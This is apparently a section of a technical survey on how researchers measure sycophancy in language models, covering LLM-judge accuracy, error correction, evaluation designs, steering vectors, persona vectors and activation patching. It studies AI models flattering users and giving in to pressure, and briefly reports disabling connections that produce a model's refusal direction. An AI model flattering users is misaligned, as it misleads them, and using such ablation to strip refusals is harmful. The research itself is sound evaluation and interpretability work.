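### How far to trust the judge

In all of these designs, a reply counts as flattering only if the judge notices the flattery. Jain and colleagues show how this can fail. Besides their warm, approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding personas, they tested a neutral persona and one that resisted flattery. GPT-4o-mini scored 5,000 replies from 0 to 1 on each of six features.

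| Feature | Warm | Approval-seeking | Conflict-avoiding | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to correct errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Avoidance of conflict | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Giving in to pressure | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Flattery | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The top three features scored at or near the maximum for all three sycophantic personas, so they distinguished sycophancy from neutral behaviour but not one kind of sycophancy from another. Agreement with the user and depth of reasoning also barely varied between the three personas, and only flattery clearly distinguished them.

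The judge named the correct persona in 57.8% of replies, against 20% by chance. The persona that resisted flattery helped raise this average, as the judge recognised it 92.2% of the time. The rate was 72.0% for the approval-seeking persona, 48.6% for the warm one and 18.7% for the conflict-avoiding one, which is slightly below chance. The judge mistook about half of the conflict-avoiding replies for warm ones.

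A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did almost as well overall, at 57.5%. The two judges' total sycophancy scores correlated at 0.95, but Claude recognised the conflict-avoiding persona twice as often and the warm one less often. Two judges can therefore agree closely on how sycophantic a reply is but disagree on the kind of sycophancy.

The problem may be in the replies as much as in the judges. In one scenario, a doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment, and all three sycophantic personas thank him warmly and don't mention the doubts. No reader could reliably tell from those replies whether warmth or fear motivated them. Jain and colleagues didn't ask people to try, so there is no human score for comparison.

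People can check a judge on traits that are visible in the text. For the toolkit, one of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of replies for ten traits without seeing the judge's answers. When the researcher and the judge both marked a trait as relevant, they picked the same reply 86% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 61% for "more factually correct" to 100% for traits such as refusing to answer. Refusals are rare, so the 100% figure for them probably comes from only a handful of pairs. None of the ten traits was flattery. The judge also tended to pick the same replies as more factual, more confident and better structured, which may partly reflect a general preference for those replies.

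For *ELEPHANT*, three people labelled 150 replies for each feature, and GPT-4o matched the majority label at least 83% of the time. Errors at that rate can still distort a score that depends on two labels. Suppose a model validates exactly one side of every dispute, and the judge mislabels 17% of replies, whether or not they are validating. The judge will report that the model validated both sides in about 14% of pairs (0.83 × 0.17), when the true rate is zero.

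A tester can measure such errors and correct for them. For a hidden choice between "flattering" and "frank", the tester tells the model openly which trait to adopt and counts how often the judge recognises it. If the judge recognises flattery with probability a and frankness with probability b, and names flattery in a share q of the real tests, then the true share p follows from

q = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b), so p = (q + b − 1)/(a + b − 1)

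With a = 0.9, b = 0.7 and q = 0.6, p is 0.5, so the apparent preference for flattery comes entirely from the judge's errors. The correction works only if openly instructed replies are as easy to recognise as real ones, but the instructed ones are probably more exaggerated. If a + b is close to 1, the judge is guessing and no correction can help.

The judge should assess one visible feature, such as praise of the user's ability, rather than decide which reply is better, because many evaluators like flattery. Direct comparison can still rank two replies that would both get full marks if scored separately.

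### Control, realism and cost

The costs below are for 100 items and one model, with one reply per version. The last two rows include both presentation orders.

| Design | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dispute from both sides | Same events, different wording and emphasis | High for one-off advice | 200 replies, 200 judgements |
| Live five-turn conversations with three users | Same topic and plan, but the conversations drift apart | Highest, though a model plays the user | 1,500 replies, 1,500 user messages, 300 judgements |
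| Fixed history with two endings | Everything but the last message | Moderate, lower if another model wrote the history | 200 replies, 200 judgements, plus the histories |
| Hidden choice of trait | Same message and options, but the trait has a name | Low, since users don't give such instructions | 200 replies, 200 judgements |
| Two replies compared on one trait | Depends on how the tester obtained the replies | Depends on the prompts | 200 replies, 200 judgements |

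A fixed history is best for showing that one remark by the user changes the model's behaviour. Live conversations are better for estimating how often users will encounter that behaviour, and they are worth the expense when a trait builds up over several turns. A tester with a small budget can use live conversations to find the turn at which the model's behaviour usually changes, then replay the history up to that point with two versions of the user's next message. Human labels are likely to be the largest expense in any of these designs, because the judge must be checked again for every new trait.

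## Using minimal pairs to locate a trait inside a model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and after each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. These numbers reflect the topic, the grammar, the tone and much else, so nobody can find flattery by inspecting the activations for a single flattering reply. But if two replies differ only in flattery, subtracting one reply's activations from the other's should remove what they share and leave the flattery.

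Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, applied this reasoning to grammar. They ran 150,000 sentence pairs in English, Chinese and Russian through 104 models and subtracted the activations for each ungrammatical sentence from those for its grammatical partner. They then compared these differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The differences were clearly more similar between pairs that tested the same narrow point of grammar than between pairs that tested different points.

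The results of the subtraction were also slightly more alike when the sentences had similar meanings, so some of the content remained. Because each layer combines a token with its context, the same grammatical error can change the activations differently in a sentence about a hospital than in one about a football match.

### Word pairs

Single words are the easiest case, because both can appear in one prompt. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, asked models questions such as "What's more positive: sad or happy?" and recorded the activations for each of the two words. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the model's choice from its activations:

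log odds of choosing a over b = θ · (hₐ − h_b)

Here hₐ and h_b are the activations for the two words, θ is a learned list of weights, and θ · h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its matching weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with each word's strength set to θ · h. On average across the layers of Mistral 7B, the probe predicted 94% of the model's choices between emotions and 79% of its choices between numbers.

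Tang and colleagues then applied probes trained on harmless words to comparisons that the models declined to make. For Mistral, the probe ranked European countries above African ones. Tang and colleagues call this a latent preference, but it may only be an association. A probe trained to separate "happy" from "sad" could also separate two countries because one appears in grimmer news stories. The ranking also can't show whether the model uses the difference when it writes.

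### Steering vectors

A steering vector tests whether a direction in the activations affects behaviour. The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Collect n pairs of texts, where x⁺ has the target feature and x⁻ lacks it.
2. Run each text through the model and record its activations h at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over several.
3. Subtract within each pair and average the results: v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]
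4. Add the vector at the same layer while the model replies to a new prompt: h′ = h + αv. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it.
5. Score the replies at several layers and values of α, using prompts that did not contribute to the vector.

Suppose a layer's activation for each token had only three numbers. A flattering and a plain reply about a cover letter have activations (4, 7, 1) and (1, 7, 0), a difference of (3, 0, 1). A flattering and a plain reply about a poem have (6, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 1), a difference of (3, 0, −1). The average difference is (3, 0, 0). The second number depends on the topic, so it cancels when one reply is subtracted from the other. The third differs by accident, and those differences cancel in the average. But if the third number depends on length and the flattering reply is always longer, adding more pairs won't remove that difference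 from the average.

The average of the differences between paired texts equals the difference between the two groups' averages, so shuffling which texts are paired would produce the same vector. Pairing helps because it gives the two groups the same mix of topics with few texts. It also lets researchers check whether the individual differences point in the same direction. If half the differences in the flattery pairs point one way and half point another, the average may not represent any of them.

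### An answer letter or a full reply

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) credits Nina Rimsky and colleagues with formalising this method in 2024 as Contrastive Activation Addition. In its original form, both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the trait and the other with the letter of the answer that doesn't. The researcher reads the model's activations at the answer letter in each text.

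This controls the text almost perfectly, since everything before the last token is identical. It also brings in the letter itself. If the flattering answer is A in a share s of the pairs, the average difference is roughly

v = trait difference + (2s − 1) × (difference between A and B)

Counterbalancing sets s to one half and removes the second term. But the model reads the flattery in an option and writes only a letter, so the vector may represent endorsing a description of flattery more than producing flattery.

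Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use full replies instead. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. It also writes 40 questions, half for computing the vector and half for testing it. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. To compute the vector, researchers average the activations over the tokens of each reply, then subtract the average for replies under the suppressing prompts from the average for replies under the encouraging ones.

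These replies show the trait as the model would write it, but only the questions are matched. The flattering replies may also be longer, warmer and less informative. Averaging over tokens keeps long replies from counting more than short ones, but it dilutes the trait in long replies. A five-token compliment is a quarter of a 20-token reply but a twentieth of a 100-token reply. The system prompts also differ, and the model is still processing them when the researchers record the activations, so part of the vector may represent having been told to flatter. The tester could reduce this effect by running the finished replies through the model again without the instruction, or by using matched rewrites, which have errors of their own.

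Feng and colleagues tested vectors for ten personality traits, with a judge model scoring the replies from 0 to 100. Raising α from 0 to 2 increased the score for "outgoing" from 45 to 98, but "self-interested" only rose from 8 to 21. "Dependable" stayed at about 93 because the model already sounded dependable. A vector that doesn't raise a trait may still represent it, so the tester should also try negative values of α.

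### Activation patching

A steering vector averages over many pairs, while activation patching works on one pair at a time by copying activations from the model's run on one text into its run on the other.

Suppose the prompts are "I love this poem. Is it good?" and "I hate this poem. Is it good?" The tester measures the preference as log P("Yes") − log P("No"), and gets 2.0 for the first prompt and −1.0 for the second. The tester then runs the "hate" prompt again, but at one layer replaces the activations for "poem" with those saved from the "love" prompt. The later layers continue from the altered numbers. If the preference is now 0.5, the patch has restored half the difference:

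share restored = (patched − hate) / (love − hate) = (0.5 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 50%

Copying activations from one run into the other, one layer and token at a time, maps where the difference matters. The map is easy to read when only one token differs. Tokens before the change, such as "I", have the same activations in both runs, so copying them has no effect. Each later token has an exact counterpart in the other run.

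If the second prompt were instead "This poem is one that I can't stand. Is it good?", its third word would be "is", while the first prompt's third word is "this". Copying the third position from one prompt to the other would transfer a different word along with any information about the user's opinion, and the preference might change only because the sentence no longer makes sense. Two sentences of equal length have the same problem if their word order differs. The tester could patch only the shared question at the end, but that would miss the user's statement of opinion.

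Full replies add a second difficulty. Once two replies diverge, there is no common next token at which to compare "Yes" with "No".

### Tracing refusal and sycophancy

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, get round both difficulties by holding the reply fixed. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same questions with an instruction to be sycophantic or not to be. For each question they stored one sycophantic and one normal answer, and measured

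M = mean log probability per token of the sycophantic answer − the same for the normal answer

M was 0.25 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.15 under the opposite one, a shift of 0.40. The same two answers appear after each instruction, so their tokens match one for one, and fixed differences in length or vocabulary between the answers cannot explain the shift.

The researchers then copied layer 20 activations from the non-sycophantic run into the sycophantic run at every answer token. Copying the full activations removed 81% of the shift. Copying only the component along a sycophancy vector, computed with the persona-vector method, removed 30%, and copying everything except that component removed 49%. The vector affects sycophancy, but most of the instruction's effect comes from outside it.

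Refusal looked much simpler than sycophancy. When the researchers disabled 3,000 connections between parts of the model that help produce its refusal direction, the log odds of refusing a harmful request fell from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the component along the refusal vector brought them back to 4.1, a recovery of 94%. This percentage is not directly comparable with the one for sycophancy. The researchers had chosen the disabled connections for their effect on the refusal component, so restoring it was likely to help, whereas the sycophancy test used the broader change that an instruction produces.

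For free-form replies, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compare the steered and unsteered model after the same opening words. They record each version's most likely next token at each position and keep the positions where the two differ. They use these positions to look for the connections that carry the effect of steering.

Steering against sycophancy needed only a small set of the model's connections. Steering without that restriction lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through only 2,998 connections lowered it to 39.4. A random set of the same size left it at 79.7. But the ordinary effect of the sycophantic instruction depended on far more connections. When the researchers preserved only 9,776 connections chosen for that effect, the score fell from 82 to 27. They had to preserve about 100,000 to keep it at 75, close to the normal 80.5. The small set of connections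 that is enough for steering is therefore not necessarily the set the model uses without steering.

### Sycophancy as a mixture of traits

If one vector accounts for only part of sycophancy, the rest might lie along the directions of other traits. Before their work on warm, approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding personas, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, proposed that several such combinations could produce it. One of their formulas is

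sycophancy ≈ agreeableness − conscientiousness

They built 200 contrasting pairs for sycophancy and 200 for each of the six traits in HEXACO, a personality model similar to the Big Five. In four small Llama and Qwen models, the sycophancy vector was most similar to the extraversion vector and had little or no similarity to the conscientiousness vector. This result does not support the second term of that formula.

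Two trait vectors may be similar because the texts used to produce them share a style. If the sycophantic and extraverted examples are both enthusiastic, their vectors will share a component for enthusiasm, whether or not extraversion contributes to sycophancy. Jain and colleagues also report that the sycophancy vector is notably similar to the one for honesty-humility, which they attribute to modesty. But HEXACO describes people who score *low* on honesty-humility as flattering others to get what they want, so politeness in the examples is a plausible alternative explanation. The paper measures only similarity. A much stronger test would be to add the proposed combination of vectors to a model and check whether the model becomes sycophantic.

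Vectors computed separately for different traits can still overlap. Feng and colleagues found that most of their personality vectors were close to perpendicular, but that "nervous" and "careless" pointed in partly the same direction, perhaps because text about anxious people often mentions inattention too.

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of applying two vectors at once by steering Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 general traits, including sycophancy, humour and optimism, for 171 combinations in total. They call a trait natural if the model already shows it strongly and steering adds little, and steerable if it starts lower and steering raises it. They counted a trait as weakened if its score in a pair was more than 20 points below its score when steered alone.

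| Traits combined | Combinations | Both stayed strong | One dominated | Both weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Sycophancy was one of the steerable traits, so increasing it together with a second trait may weaken both. The table doesn't establish that such traits conflict, because both vectors were at the highest strength and their sum may have pushed the activations so far from normal that the writing deteriorated. Steering with random vectors of the same size would have tested this explanation, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run that control.

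### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one vector as the trait. For a small push, the model's output scores change approximately as

new scores ≈ old scores + αJv

where J is a table of how much each output score changes when each activation changes. If some direction u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv. Suppose three activations affect two output scores, and each score depends on one of the first two activations. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) then have identical effects, as does any other value in the third place. No quantity of behavioural data could reveal which vector the model "really" uses.

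The algebra is sound under the linear approximation, but it requires directions that have no effect for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that such directions make up most of the space, based on activations from 200 prompts. Their set-up takes one set of activations from each prompt, so the data can't span more than 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, whatever effect the other dimensions have. The estimate is also based on the directions in which activations vary, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether these are the directions that affect the output.

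Their experiments added random perpendicular directions to vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two models. On average, the additions changed the measured trait by less than 0.2 standard deviations, but they did change the output. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B, steering moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular direction of the same size moved them by a further 40.9, a large change that the formality classifier did not detect.

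The paper reports that replacing the vector with a random one changed the scores more than adding a perpendicular one did. Geometry alone could explain much of this difference, because replacing a vector with a random one of equal length moves the activations about √2 times as far as adding a perpendicular one. Adding would therefore have about 0.71 times the effect of replacing even if every direction mattered equally. Qwen's ratios ran from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, and are somewhat better evidence that some directions matter more than others.

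In another comparison, two methods of computing a sentiment vector for Llama gave results with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the steered replies had similar sentiment. Partly opposite vectors should push sentiment in opposite directions, so perhaps neither had much effect at that strength. The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the title states. Quite different vectors can produce similar scores on a trait classifier, and successful steering does not prove that a vector represents only that trait.

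A more ordinary source of ambiguity is that the two prompts in a pair can differ in more than the trait, as they do in the paper's examples. The formality pair is "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went." The reader, the medium and the relationship all change along with the formality. The agreeableness pair contrasts warmly supporting a colleague's proposal with sharply pushing back on it, so tone and agreement change together. A closer pair for formality would be "Tell your manager in formal English how the quarter went" and the same sentence with "casual" in place of "formal". Better pairs can remove these confounds, but no choice of pairs can rule out directions that have no effect on the output.

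### Separating two features with four texts

If two features always change together, the stronger one can dominate the vector. Let a be the average change in activations due to flattery and b the change due to length, and suppose every flattering reply in the set is long and every plain one short. The difference of means is then a + b. Relative to the midpoint of the set, a short flattering reply has activations (a − b)/2, so its score along the vector is

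(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2

If length changes the activations more than flattery does, this number is negative and the vector classes the short flattering reply as plain.

Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, show the same pattern. Researchers trained classifiers to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. The classifiers had learned to detect the language rather than the code. The researchers repeated this with 663 combinations drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a single strength score. Probes on the model's activations followed the feature with the higher score in 96.5% of held-out combinations. Sycophancy and lying were among the weakest features, while those that run through a whole passage, such as its language, were among the strongest. Exaggerating the weaker feature barely helped the probes. The work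 was exploratory and relied on passages written by a language model, but it gives a tester good reason to expect that a probe for sycophancy will detect something else if the texts also differ in other ways.

The four-version (2×2) design that separates warmth from length in reward scores also works on activations. In this invented example, a layer has two numbers, one that follows flattery and one that follows length:

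| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 1) | (1, 7) |
| Flattering | (3, 1) | (3, 7) |

A tester who compares only long flattering replies with short plain ones gets the vector (2, 6). It gives the short flattering reply a score of 2×3 + 6×1 = 12 and the long plain reply 2×1 + 6×7 = 44, so it ranks the wrong one as more flattering. With all four texts, the tester compares flattering with plain separately at each length and averages:

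flattery vector = ½ [(flattering long − plain long) + (flattering short − plain short)]

This gives (2, 0), and the same two replies score 6 and 2 on it. Comparing long replies with short ones at each level of flattery gives (0, 6), a vector for length.

The tester should also compare the two differences before averaging them. If they are far apart, it is better to report two vectors or to limit the claim to one length.

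All four versions need to be in the set. In the experiments on correlated features, classifiers given a third combination with the intended label handled the missing fourth correctly in 69% of cases, and most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying. Each further feature doubles the number of versions, so separating five features completely takes 32 versions of every text. A tester who can't produce that many can use the 2×2 design for the off-target feature that best predicts the target one, then steer the model with the resulting vector and with random vectors of the same size. If the flattery vector increases praise and the random vectors don't, the effect is unlikely to come from the size of the vector alone.
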